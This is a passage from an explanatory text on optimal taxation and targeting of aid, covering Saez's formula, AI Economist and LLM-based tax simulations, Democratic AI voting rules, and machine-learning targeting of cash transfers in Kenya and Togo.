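Higher taxes on the rich raise money that a government can share out, but they also give people less reason to earn. James Mirrlees put this trade-off into mathematical form in 1971. In 2001 Emmanuel Saez derived a short formula for the best tax rate in the top bracket:

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e)

Here e is the elasticity of income, the percentage by which top earners' income rises when the share they keep of each extra dollar rises by 1%. The number a describes the top tail of the income distribution. It is the average income in the top bracket divided by the gap between that average and the bracket's threshold, so a thicker tail means a smaller a. Finally, g is the welfare weight on top earners: how much one more dollar for them counts compared with one more dollar for the average person. (It is a different quantity from the g in the Atkinson function.)

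Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, set out the derivation. Suppose the top bracket starts at $200,000 and people in it earn $600,000 on average, so a is 1.5, and suppose e is 0.25. The government raises the top rate by one percentage point. If nobody changes their behavior, it collects 1% of the $400,000 above the threshold, or $4,000 per top earner. Top earners are $4,000 poorer, which counts as a loss of g times $4,000. They also earn a little less, so the government loses some of the tax it was already collecting. At the best rate, the gain and the two losses cancel out:

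| Top rate before the increase | Extra tax at unchanged incomes | Tax lost because people earn less | Net gain if g = 0 | Net gain if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4,000 | $1,500 | $2,500 | $500 |
| 57% | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 73% | $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | −$2,000 |

With g at 0, the government gives no weight to top earners' losses and raises their tax rate until further increases would bring in no more revenue, at about 73%. With g at 0.5, it stops at about 57%. No one can determine from tax records which value of g is right, because g is a judgment about how much a rich person's dollar should count. A utilitarian who thinks top earners get a tenth as much welfare from a dollar as the average person does would set g at 0.1 and choose a rate of 71%.

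The value of the elasticity e is a factual question, but it affects the optimal rate just as much. Doubling e to 0.5 while keeping g at 0 also gives 57%, so someone who proposes that rate may care about top earners or may expect them to cut back more in response to taxes. *Deep mechanism design*, a review of the field by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), reports that optimal tax rates can range from roughly 20% to 80% depending on the assumed elasticity.

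Saez's method also covers lower brackets. An extra point of tax on income between $50,000 and $60,000 takes $100 from everyone who earns more than $60,000, but it discourages only people inside that band from earning more. The derivation assumes that changing one bracket's rate doesn't affect incomes in the other brackets, an assumption that a simulation can drop.

### An economy of four agents

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulated economy that looks like a simple video game. In the smallest version, four agents move around a map of 25 by 25 squares. They collect wood and stone, trade them for coins, and can use one piece of each to build a house. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each agent's utility is

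u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

where C is the agent's coins after tax, L is the effort spent so far, and η sets how quickly extra coins lose their value.

The agents start without any rules about when to work or trade. They try different actions, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that raised their utility more likely in future. The most skilled agent learns to buy materials and build houses, while the others learn to gather wood and stone and sell them.

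A separate program, the planner, sets the taxes. A game lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner picks a rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five percentage points, and at the end of the year the agents get the revenue back in equal shares. The planner has data on prices and what each agent owns, but not on how skilled each agent is. It also learns by trial and error, with social welfare as its reward.

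Training both sides at once is unstable because each change in taxes alters what the agents should do. An inexperienced agent that faces very high taxes may also learn that work is never worthwhile and stop working. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the agents practice without taxes for 50 million steps while the penalty for effort gradually rose. They then trained both sides for another billion steps with taxes, which were mostly random at first so that the agents would learn to cope with many schedules.

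As a check, Zheng and colleagues simulated a much simpler economy, in which 100 agents each choose only how much to work. The planner's tax schedule in that economy was nearly the same as the one given by Saez's formula.

### What the planner maximized

Zheng and colleagues gave the planner one of two objectives. They call one of them utilitarian, but it is not a plain average. It weights each agent by the inverse of income, so a unit of utility for an agent with 20 coins counts five times as much as a unit for an agent with 100. The objective therefore favors the poor twice, through the utilitarian adjustment for what an extra coin is worth to them and through something close to a prioritarian weight on their utility. (The article is inconsistent about which income it means: the main text refers to income before tax, while the formula uses the coins an agent holds.)

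The other objective is equality times productivity, and it does not include effort. Productivity is the sum of all incomes. Equality is 1 if all agents have the same amount and 0 if one agent has everything.

We can apply these objectives to Rosa, Sam and Tess from the first section if we treat their welfare numbers as incomes and ignore effort:

| Objective | A (10, 6, 2) | B (7, 6, 4) | C (5, 5, 5) | First choice |
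|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 6.00 | 5.67 | 5.00 | A |
| Average weighted by inverse income | 3.91 | 5.36 | 5.00 | B |
| Equality times productivity | 10 | 14 | 15 | C |

The weighted averages equal the Atkinson function's equally distributed equivalents when the priority to the worse off is set at 2. Under equality times productivity, an extra coin for the richest person never changes the score, because the higher total and the greater inequality cancel out exactly. If Rosa had 9 under policy A instead of 10, the score would still be 10. This corresponds to a weight of zero on the top earner in Saez's formula.

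### The gains and who paid for them

Zheng and colleagues compared the planner's taxes with no taxes, with a version of the 2018 US federal income tax, and with a tax based on Saez's formula. The gains over the Saez tax were:

| | Four agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Utility weighted by inverse income | more than 8% | more than 2% |
| Equality times productivity | more than 12% | 8.6% |

The percentages for utility are hard to interpret because, like the Atkinson function's rankings, they depend on where we set zero. If we add 50 to everyone's utility, scores of 50 and 54 become 100 and 104, and an 8% gain becomes 4%. Equality times productivity does not have this problem, since it is measured in coins.

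The Saez tax in these comparisons was well tuned. Zheng and colleagues first estimated the elasticity in the usual way, from total income under various flat taxes, and got about 0.87. They then tried many other values, found that the formula produced the most welfare at about 3, and used that instead. In the top-rate example above, with g at 0, raising the elasticity from 0.87 to 3 lowers the rate from 43% to 18%.

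In the four-agent economy, the Saez tax rates fell as income rose. Skill in the game has a maximum, so the income distribution has a thin upper tail, which makes high top rates less useful. US rates, by contrast, rise with income. The planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest on the brackets on either side, 9 to 39 and 160 to 510.

In their review, Tacchetti and colleagues describe tax rates above 50% at every income level and up to 80% on lower incomes. These rates are hard to reconcile with the much lower ones that Zheng and colleagues report for several brackets. Tacchetti and colleagues may be describing an earlier version of the study.

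The most skilled agent bore most of the cost of the planner's schedule, transferring 46% more to the others than under the taxes used for comparison. The least skilled agents earned 9% more from trading, and incomes were at least 9% more equal. Incomes above 510 coins became 92% less common. The 46% figure is measured in coins, so it excludes any effort the most skilled agent saved by earning less.

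### Tax avoidance and trade

The high-income agents learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the rate is 60% on income between 39 and 160 coins and zero on everything else. An agent who earns 160 coins in each of two years pays about 73 coins a year, or 145 in total. An agent who earns 320 in one year and nothing in the next pays about 73 in total.

Bunching income into one year lowers an agent's tax only if rates are lower at the top than in the middle. Under the US schedule, where rates keep rising, bunching would increase the tax, and the agents did not do it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists this kind of avoidance among the behaviors that emerged without anyone programming them. Avoidance reduced the revenue from the planner's tax, but that tax still raised more than any of the others.

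Taxes on the most skilled agent also affected the least skilled ones through trade. Only the most skilled agent earned enough to reach the bracket from 204 to 510 coins. When the rate in that bracket rose, this agent built less and bought less wood and stone. Prices fell, and so did the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who sold those materials. Saez's derivation assumes there are no such effects, and Zheng and colleagues consider this a key reason the usual estimate of elasticity worked badly.

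The two agents may still have gained overall, because their incomes here are probably pre-tax and each agent also gets a quarter of the tax revenue. A higher top rate helps them only if that share grows by more than their sales shrink.

The best schedule also varied with the map. In one set of experiments, water divided the map in two, and only the upper half had both wood and stone. When the planner maximized equality times productivity, it taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins less than incomes below 84 if the two most skilled agents lived in the upper half, and more if they did not. Repeated training on the same map produced similar schedules, so these differences are not just noise. But Zheng and colleagues say they cannot explain the schedules intuitively, so the schedules would be hard to defend to a taxpayer.

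### Language models as taxpayers and planners

In newer simulations, language models play the taxpayers and the government. Karten and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a small open model from Meta, to play 100 workers and a planner. Each worker has an earning power drawn from US census data and a persona, such as a startup founder who sees high taxes as a punishment for success or a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. The workers choose how many hours to work. The planner receives a summary of incomes and past results, then changes each bracket's rate by up to 20 percentage points at the start of a tax year.

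In one version, workers lose utility if they are dissatisfied with their taxes, and the language model playing each worker decides whether that worker is satisfied. With the seven US tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised social welfare by 93% compared with actual US rates, while a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114%. In a second version, with three brackets and workers who care only about income and effort, the Saez schedule again outperformed the planner's. According to the abstract, however, the planner improves on Saez solutions.

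The comparison favored the Saez schedules, however. Karten and colleagues found the one with seven brackets by starting from the planner's schedule, trying changes to it and keeping the best result. The comparison therefore shows that the language model missed a better schedule close to its own, but it doesn't show that theory alone would have found that schedule. A stronger model might have done better. In a separate test, Llama reached 90% of the highest achievable welfare and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 98%.

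Gains of 93% and 114% also sound more impressive than they are. The objective divides each worker's utility by their pretax income and adds up the results. A worker with a utility of 10 and an income of 5 adds 2 to the total. If a new tax leads that worker to earn 4 and lowers their utility to 9, they add 2.25, so the score rises even though they are worse off. Some of the gain may also come from satisfying the personas' opinions about tax, which a language model wrote.

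In *TaxAgent*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) also let the language model choose the objective. They give the planner figures on income, wealth, productivity and equality, and prompt it to build the society "that you consider best". They don't specify a welfare weight, so the weight depends on what the model learned in training, which makes it harder to argue about than the g in Saez's formula.

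Wang and colleagues simulated 50 households for 120 months and scored each tax system by equality times productivity. From about the fortieth month, the language model's taxes scored higher than US rates, a Saez tax and no taxes. But the formula they print for the Saez tax is not the usual one. If people did not react to taxes at all, the printed formula would tax the lowest incomes at 100% and the highest at zero. If the simulation used the formula as printed, it did not test Saez's tax.

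Having no taxes led to the lowest productivity in this simulation, but to the highest in Zheng and colleagues' economy. This may be partly because wages and prices in the TaxAgent economy fall when households buy less than they produce, so moving money to people who will spend it can support incomes. Wang and colleagues also measure productivity by households' wealth. The two simulations therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the main thing a government would want to learn from them, which is whether redistribution makes a society poorer.

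### A rule designed to win votes

Karten and colleagues also let their simulated workers elect the planner. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility than the other two.

Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had earlier made votes the objective and tested the result on real people (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*). In their game, four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player always gets 10, and the other three each get the same amount, from 2 to 10. Each player decides how many coins to keep and how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among the players.

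Three of the rules come from political philosophy. "Strict egalitarian" gives everyone an equal share. "Libertarian" gives each player 1.6 times what that player put in. "Liberal egalitarian" divides the fund according to the fraction of their own coins that players put in, so giving 2 coins out of 2 earns as much as giving 10 out of 10. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others put in both of their 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and the players finish the round with:

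| Rule | Rich player | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| No fund | 10 | 2 |
| Strict egalitarian | 9.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 13 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Under either egalitarian rule, the rich player would do better by contributing nothing. In the experiments, contributions declined over time when everyone got an equal share. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more but the rich ones did not, which left less to share.

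To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played and voted in earlier versions of the game. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that would win the most votes from these imitation players. Finally, new human players tried the learned rule and a rival for ten rounds each, without an explanation of either, and voted on which to play again for money.

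| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| People trained to divide the fund | 62.4% |

The learned rule is similar to the liberal egalitarian one, but it pays almost nothing to players who put in less than about half of their coins. Koster and colleagues write that the rule helps those who start with less at the expense of those who start with more. The rich player therefore does worse than under the libertarian rule, and anyone who gives little also loses.

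The learned rule was least successful when inequality was greatest. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the same study, lists the votes for each set of endowments. When one player got 10 coins and the others got 2 each, only 43.5% of votes favored the learned rule over the liberal egalitarian one. The published article combines this case with the next most unequal one, for an overall share of 47.4%, and treats the result as a tie.

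### Votes and welfare weights

Votes measure how many people prefer a rule, not how much they gain from it. In the example above, switching from the libertarian to the liberal egalitarian rule gives three players 1.8 coins each and costs the rich player 5.5. If each player voted for the rule that gave them more coins, the switch would win by three votes to one, even if it also wasted a coin or two.

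The rich player had some protection. The rule trained on self-interested simulated players gave most of the fund to the three poorer players. Real players who started with more soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the poorer players ended up worse off too. A rule designed to win votes therefore has to leave the rich player enough to keep contributing. In Saez's formula, this restraint comes from e, the response of the rich, and would apply even if g were zero. A minority that contributes little lacks this protection because withdrawing its contributions would barely shrink the fund.

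Koster and colleagues call this danger the "tyranny of the majority". They note that it is less severe in their game because the poorer players always outnumber the rich one, and suggest that a designer could add protections for minorities to the objective.

The voting model also contains an implicit welfare weight. Koster and colleagues found in pilot games that the best predictor of a person's vote was the payout divided by that person's starting coins, so they made the imitation players vote according to that ratio. If all four players are equally undecided, one extra coin for a player who starts with 2 wins as much support as five extra coins for a player who starts with 10. This weight is close to the inverse-income weight that Zheng and colleagues chose, but Koster and colleagues based theirs on how people voted.

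### From toy economies to real taxpayers

Researchers are still extending these simulations. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) tests a new type of planner in Zheng and colleagues' four-agent economy. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) adds a basic income to TaxAI, a simulator in which the government also learns to tax wealth and consumption. *Hierarchical Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Group Tax Game* (2026) deals with taxes on several groups, and *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) deals with taxation when AI agents act on people's behalf.

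Tacchetti and colleagues, who include researchers from both the AI Economist and Democratic AI, wrote in June 2025 that the field was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage. They added that practitioners themselves do not consider such designs ready for government use, especially for redistributing wealth. Zheng, Trott and colleagues had already warned in their 2021 preprint, *The AI Economist*, against applying their conclusions to any specific real economy.

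The simulated taxpayers may not behave like people, which is one reason for caution. Zheng and colleagues' agents train for a billion steps to maximize a simple utility function, whereas people rely on rules of thumb and often care more about losses than equal gains. An early version of the AI Economist study included a test with human volunteers, but Tacchetti and colleagues describe the results as "somewhat equivocal", and the published article omits them. Using language models as taxpayers makes the behavior more varied, but a model trained on many opinions about tax may still poorly predict how many hours a nurse will work after a tax rise.

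The simulation's small scale matters too. Zheng and colleagues adjusted skills and effort costs so that incomes would roughly match the US distribution. But with four agents, the top of that distribution is a single builder, and everyone who sells wood or stone depends heavily on that builder's orders. In a country with millions of buyers, a higher top rate could still reduce demand for what poorer people sell, but the effect on any one seller might be tiny or spread across many industries. The simulation gives a reason to look for this effect in real data, but it cannot be used to estimate the effect's size.

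The simulations are more convincing as counterexamples. Four agents are enough to show that Saez's formula can miss the best schedule when people trade with one another, and that a schedule with its highest rates in the middle gives people a reason to bunch their income. A tax authority could use trained agents to search for loopholes in a proposed schedule before it becomes law, without relying on the simulation to choose the rates. It could then check real tax records to see whether people could exploit those loopholes.

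Democratic AI has the advantage of using real people and real money, but the stakes were small, with participants earning up to £8 for a session of 20 to 30 minutes. They also received their coins at random, so the rich player had not earned the 10 coins. People may be more willing to share random winnings than a salary, so a rule that wins votes in this game could be unpopular with taxpayers who believe they worked for what they have.

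## Cash transfers: the poorest or those who gain most

Governments rarely have enough money to help everyone in need, so they have to choose whom to help. Most anti-poverty programs target the poorest households. Machine learning can now predict how much a cash transfer would help each household, and those who would gain most are often not the poorest. Doctors also have to weigh need against benefit when they allocate donor organs.

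Suppose a program has one grant left. A widow who lives alone consumes $400 a year, and the grant would raise that by $150. A family of six consumes $900 per person a year, and the grant would raise the family's total by $250. A program that maximizes total consumption gives the grant to the family. If it instead maximizes the sum of the logarithms of each person's consumption, it gives the grant to the widow, because her gain is 0.32 and the family's combined gain is 0.27.

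### An experiment in 653 Kenyan villages

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, study this choice using a large experiment in rural western Kenya. GiveDirectly, a charity that Niehaus co-founded, provided the money.

The researchers drew lots to decide which of 653 villages would receive transfers. In those villages, GiveDirectly paid every household with a thatched roof, a simple sign of poverty that applied to 35% to 40% of households. Each received about $1,000 in three installments over eight months, with no further payments afterwards. Because prices are lower in Kenya, this bought as much as $1,871 would in the United States, or about three-quarters of what an average household in the area spent in a year. (All other amounts from the study are also in price-adjusted dollars.)

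Interviewers visited households before the transfers and again 9 to 31 months after the payments were due to start. The analysis covers 4,749 households with thatched roofs, some in villages that received money and some in others that did not. Each gain is therefore the difference from what similar households had without a transfer.

### How a forest predicts a gain

Researchers cannot observe the same household both with and without a transfer, so they must estimate its gain by comparing similar households. Deciding which households count as similar is difficult. For this, Haushofer and colleagues used generalized random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees.

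A decision tree sorts households with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have more than four members or own livestock. The algorithm picks the questions that best separate households with high consumption from those with low consumption when it predicts poverty, and households that the transfer helped a lot from those it helped little when it predicts gains. Suppose one branch ends with 20 large households that own livestock. If the ten that received money consume $4,300 a year on average and the other ten $3,800, the estimated gain for such a household is $500.

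A single tree is unreliable because two groups of ten can easily differ by chance. A forest grows each tree on a different random part of the data and combines the results. Each tree uses some households to choose the questions and others to make the estimate, so a group that did well by chance is less likely to be classed as responsive. Haushofer and colleagues also divided the sample into five parts, predicted the results for each part from the other four, and repeated this 150 times with different divisions.

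The forest's inputs were 16 facts about each household, including its size, whether the person interviewed was a widow, what work that person did, and how many meals they had eaten the day before. Welfare agencies already collect such facts for proxy means tests, which estimate poverty from characteristics that are easy to check. Household size was by far the most useful for predicting both poverty and gains.

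### The poorest half and the most-helped half

An earlier draft of the study, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, compares two groups. One is the half of households that the forest expects to be poorest without a transfer, and the other is the half that it expects to gain most from one. The researchers measured poverty per person but gains per household, since every household received the same amount. The figures are the actual averages in each group, and the groups differ a little for each outcome:

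| | Poorest half | Most-helped half |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption per person, no transfer | $503 | $911 |
| Household's gain in yearly consumption | $247 | $405 |
| Assets per person, no transfer | $53 | $336 |
| Household's gain in assets | $154 | $188 |
| Yearly income per person, no transfer | $170 | $323 |
| Household's gain in yearly income | $79 | $94 |

For consumption, only 26% of the most-helped half are also in the poorest half, compared with the 50% expected if the two rankings were unrelated. If a program can pay 50 out of 100 households, the same 13 get the money under either rule. Switching from the poorest to the most-helped moves the transfer from 37 households to 37 others and raises the total gain in yearly consumption by 64%, from about $12,000 to about $20,000.

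The difference in poverty between the two halves is well established, but the difference in gains is less certain. For consumption, the 95% confidence interval that Haushofer and colleagues prefer runs from a $268 advantage for the most-helped half to a $31 advantage for the poorest half. A separate test rejects the hypothesis that every household's consumption rose by the same amount. The equivalent tests for assets and income do not (p = 0.53 and 0.38), so the smaller gaps in those rows could easily be due to chance.

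The trade-off also depends on using a good prediction method. When the researchers used ordinary regression to pick the groups, it predicted that the half of households it ranked as gaining most would gain $821 in consumption. They actually gained $351, less than half the prediction and hardly more than the $335 gained by the half it ranked as poorest. An agency that relied on regression to choose who would gain most would have overpromised, and would have passed over poorer households for almost no extra gain.

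### How much priority it takes to prefer the poorest

A program doesn't have to choose between the two halves. It can weigh each household's predicted gain by how poor its members are and pay the households with the highest weighted gains. Haushofer and colleagues did this with the function

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy)) / α

where y is consumption per person and α sets the priority given to the poor. When α is zero, the function is simply y. The welfare weight on an extra dollar is e^(−αy), so it falls with the size of the gap between two people, whereas the weight in the Atkinson function depends on the ratio. They preferred this function because their model occasionally predicts negative amounts, which have no logarithm.

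One can read α from how people gamble. Someone with an α of 0.001 would accept $49 for sure instead of an even chance of $100 or nothing, and someone with an α of 0.015 would accept $33. A laboratory study in Nairobi found an average of about 0.001. The weights in this table compare a dollar for a person at $503, the average in the poorest half, with a dollar for a person at $911. The last two columns give the share of the best recipients who belong to the poorest half:

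| α | Sure amount equal to the gamble | Weight on the poorer person's dollar | 2022 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | 1 | 26% | 26% |
| 0.001 | $49 | 1.5 | 29% | 54% |
| 0.0075 | $41 | 21 | 35% | 91% |
| 0.015 | $33 | 455 | 36% | 96% |

The draft's figures are hard to believe. If a dollar for the poorer person counts 455 times as much, ordinary differences in gains could not keep nearly two-thirds of the transfers away from the poorest half. The average gains in consumption are the same in both versions, so the change is probably in the welfare calculation, most likely because the researchers corrected a mistake there.

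They also changed their conclusion. In 2022 they wrote that targeting only the poorest was generally unattractive "even when the social planner's preferences are highly redistributive". The published abstract says this holds "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive". The new wording is easier to defend. At an α of 0.0075, where nine in ten of the best recipients come from the poorest half, a dollar for the poorer person counts 21 times as much. A g of about 5 in the Atkinson function would give the same weight.

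The published version also reports results for the Atkinson function itself. With logarithms (a g of 1), 43% of the best recipients are in the poorest half, rising to 64% at a g of 4. The researchers first shifted everyone's consumption so that the lowest value was $200. This shift affects the rankings, as the choice of zero point did for Rosa, Sam and Tess.

Most agencies will want a simpler rule, such as paying only the poorest half or only the most-helped half. The draft says that paying the poorest half becomes better at an α of 0.012 for consumption and assets and 0.010 for income, but the averages in the first table suggest a much lower figure. The most-helped half gain 1.64 times as much consumption as the poorest half, so paying the poorest half is better once each dollar they gain counts more than 1.64 times as much. This happens at an α of about 0.0012, a rough estimate that ignores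 differences within each half. At average consumption, that α gives the poor slightly less priority than logarithmic utility does.

For someone with fairly ordinary views about inequality, the two simple rules are nearly tied. The stronger finding is that a mixture beats both. At an α of 0.001, the best set of recipients includes 54% of the poorest half and 68% of the half who gain most.

### Who is passed over

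Widows and small households lose most often when a program targets gains in consumption. The published data describe the households that such a rule would choose and those it would skip:

| | Chosen | Passed over |
|---|---|---|
| People in the household | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Children | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Widows | 12% | 25% |
| Households headed by a woman | 20% | 32% |
| Average age of the household head | 40 | 44 |

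The chosen households have more working-age adults, so one adult may be free to start a business while the others farm. They were also more likely to have received a loan in the previous year and more likely to have been refused one, which suggests they had plans they could not pay for. An elderly widow may have no such plan, or nobody to carry it out.

Haushofer and colleagues warn that targeting those who gain most may deepen existing inequalities. If discrimination keeps a group from making good use of money, its measured gains will be small and the algorithm will send the money elsewhere. The group then stays poor, and its measured gains will probably be small again in the next round of data.

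At an α of 0.001, a second round of transfers would not help most of the poor households that missed the first. After the first round, 23% of all eligible households are in the poorest half but have not received a transfer. Only 11% of these households were chosen in a simulated second round. At an α of 0.015, very few poor households miss the first round, and 97% of those that do are chosen in the second.

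An agency that runs several programs could help the two groups in different ways. The draft suggests that if cash goes to those who gain most from it, other programs should remove the obstacles that keep the poorest from benefiting. It might work better to offer loans to households that have good investment opportunities but no credit, which would leave more grant money for people who cannot invest it profitably. The experiment did not offer loans, so it cannot show how many of the large gains would remain after repayment.

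### Whether a larger gain in dollars is a larger gain in welfare

The ranking of gains depends on measuring them per household. Households in the poorest half have three members on average, and those in the most-helped half have six. Dividing the average gains by household size gives about $83 per person in the poorest half and $67 in the most-helped half. The average gain per person is higher in the poorest half, but giving the transfers to that half reaches only half as many people for the same budget.

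Haushofer and colleagues' social welfare function counts every person, so they are right to prefer household totals. But their comparison mixes the effect of household size with the effect of money per person, because a fixed grant gives each member of a small household about twice as much as each member of a large one. A program could pay per person instead. Large families might still gain more from each dollar, since they share a house and a cooking fire and have more people who can work, but the experiment can't test this because every household got the same amount.

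The results for hunger differ from those for consumption. Haushofer and colleagues built a hunger index from answers about skipped meals, days without food, going to bed hungry, and meals with meat, fish or eggs, and the poorest half improved on it about as much as the most-helped half. They give more weight to the household's total food consumption, which rose by $73 in the poorest half and $131 in the most-helped half. For someone maximizing total welfare, an equal improvement on the index counts for more in a larger household because it relieves more people. But for someone who cares most about the hungriest, the index gives no reason to pass over the poorest half.

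A loss of leisure, which might accompany higher consumption, does not explain the gap. The transfer had no clear effect on weekly working hours in either half, and if anything the poorest half worked a little more.

Money from relatives and neighbors may explain part of the gap in consumption gains. After the transfers, households in the most-helped half received about $29 more from other households, while those in the poorest half received about $5 less. The $34 difference is about a fifth of that gap. If the people who sent the money had to cut their own spending, that fifth only moved welfare between households, and counting it as a gain overstates the benefit.

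The measure of asset gains excludes land and houses. If a widow spends her grant on replacing a thatched roof with a metal one, her measured assets do not rise, even though her house now stays dry. The forest would then predict that people like her gain little from cash. If she saved the money for a medical emergency, it would count as assets but not as consumption, and whether she gains less that way depends on how much she values security. The survey covered psychological well-being and health, but the targeting analysis does not use those answers.

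Whole villages received transfers at once, so a shopkeeper's gain may come partly from customers who had also received money, and it would shrink if the program paid only shopkeepers. Earlier work on the same experiment estimated that each dollar transferred raised local economic activity by $2.50. Haushofer and colleagues tried to predict which households benefited unusually from other people's transfers, but could not do so reliably. This supports their interpretation, but the test is indirect.

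Studies of other programs give mixed results. According to Haushofer and colleagues, researchers who compared ways of choosing cash recipients in Niger found no trade-off between need and impact. In Malawi, village chiefs balanced the two aims without an algorithm when they distributed subsidized farm supplies. They tended to choose households that would use the supplies more productively than those a strict poverty test would have chosen.

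### Finding the poorest from phone records in Togo

Targeting the people who gain most requires an experiment, because the algorithm has to learn from both people who got the money and people who didn't, while predicting poverty requires only a survey. The government of Togo used the second approach during the Covid-19 pandemic for Novissi, a program that paid people through their phones. The government wanted to extend the program to poor rural areas but had no register of household incomes.

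Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, surveyed a sample of people about their living standards and trained an algorithm to recognize patterns of poverty in mobile phone records. The algorithm could score the poverty of people the survey had not reached. According to *Access to Cash*, an account of the project, more than 140,000 people received a total of $10 million through GiveDirectly, or about $70 each.

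Aiken and colleagues judged the method by its exclusion errors, meaning poor people whom the program should have paid but didn't. The result depends on the baseline:

| Alternative | Exclusion errors with phone data |
|---|---|
| Choosing people by where they live | 4% to 21% fewer |
| Choosing people from a full register of households | 9% to 35% more |

These are relative changes, so if a geographic rule missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would miss between 40 and 48. The comparison with a register is hypothetical, since Togo did not have one and could not easily have built one during a pandemic. GiveDirectly says the phone method beat the other options available at the time but works best as a supplement to conventional methods.

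The people most clearly left out were those the algorithm never scored because they lacked the SIM card, phone access or voter card needed to apply. *Access to Cash* reports that the method distributed money fairly by gender and age, but a comparison based on phone records cannot include people who have none. People without phone records are likely to be poorer than average, so some of those with the strongest claim to help could not get it.

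Cost can still justify a less accurate method. Suppose it costs $5 to survey a household and a country has 100,000 households to screen. Surveying them all would use half of a $1 million budget but only 1% of a $50 million one. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) find that proxy means tests are the most accurate, but phone-based targeting is more cost-effective when the budget is small compared with the number of households to screen. They estimate that phone-based targeting would maximize welfare for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programs.

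### Reading welfare weights from an existing program

Few governments publish the welfare weights they use, but one can try to infer them from whom a program pays. This is difficult because a government may favor a household either to give its welfare more weight or because the household would gain more from the money.

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, separate the two explanations. They use machine learning to estimate how much each household gains, then look for the welfare weights that would make the program's actual ranking of households the best one. Suppose two households are tied for the last place in a program, and one would gain $200 and the other $300. If the program is maximizing weighted gains, it must give each dollar gained by the first household 1.5 times the weight of a dollar gained by the second. The same method can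 estimate the relative weights a program places on different outcomes, such as children's health and consumption.

Björkegren and colleagues applied this method to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that paid poor rural families if their children attended school and had health checks. Haushofer and colleagues summarize the result as a preference for both deprived households and those that benefit more. PROGRESA gave priority to indigenous households, but the implied welfare weight on them was lower than on others. Indigenous households benefited more from the program, and the priority they received was smaller than their larger gains alone would justify.

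This doesn't prove that Mexican officials cared less about indigenous families. They chose recipients using a poverty score, and may not have known who would gain most. The implied weights describe what the program did as if its designers had known how much each household would gain. They are still useful for an audit, because a government that sees them can decide whether it agrees with them.

### When it is worth predicting at all

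An agency can also skip individual predictions and pay everyone in the poorest places. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares this approach with individual targeting in a mathematical model. According to Jacobsen and Kohli's summary, individual targeting does better only if inequality between places is low and the budget is high.

An example shows why. Ten villages have 100 people each, and half of the 1,000 people are poor. In the unequal case, the villages have 95, 85, 75 and so on down to 5 poor people. In the equal case, each has 50. A survey would identify every poor person but cost as much as 20 transfers. The table shows how many poor people receive money:

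| | Budget of 100 transfers | Budget of 500 transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay whole villages, unequal case | 95 | 375 |
| Pay whole villages, equal case | 50 | 250 |
| Survey everyone and pay the poor | 80 | 480 |

If poverty rates differ between villages and the budget is small, the agency can pay everyone in the poorest village. Only five transfers go to people who aren't poor, which costs less than the survey. With a larger budget, the agency has to move on to villages where more people are not poor, and the wasted transfers soon cost more than the survey. If poverty rates are the same in every village, the survey is the better choice at both budgets because addresses don't help identify who is poor.

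Jacobsen and Kohli extend the model to cases where data are costly or sensitive. They find that paying whole groups is also better when data are expensive, people are poor on average, or individual welfare is hard to predict. Receiving an anti-poverty payment can reveal that someone is poor. They show that an agency can add random noise to protect people's data with little effect on which approach is better.

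Both models are about finding people in need, and they leave out the differences in gains that created the dilemma in Kenya. If gains vary a lot within a village, paying the whole village achieves less of the possible total gain, but the agency needs an experiment to find out who would gain.

Even when prediction helps, an agency may get more from expanding its program than from improving its algorithm. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) compares these options and includes a case study of long-term unemployment in Germany. Suppose 100 of 1,000 jobseekers will still be out of work in a year, and an employment office has 100 places in a support program. Its current model finds 40 of those 100 jobseekers. A better model might find 50, but the office might also reach 50 by keeping the old model and adding 40 places. Expanding the program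 is cheaper if the extra places cost less than the data and staff for a better model. It also lets everyone selected by the old model keep their place.

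## Allocating donor livers in the United Kingdom

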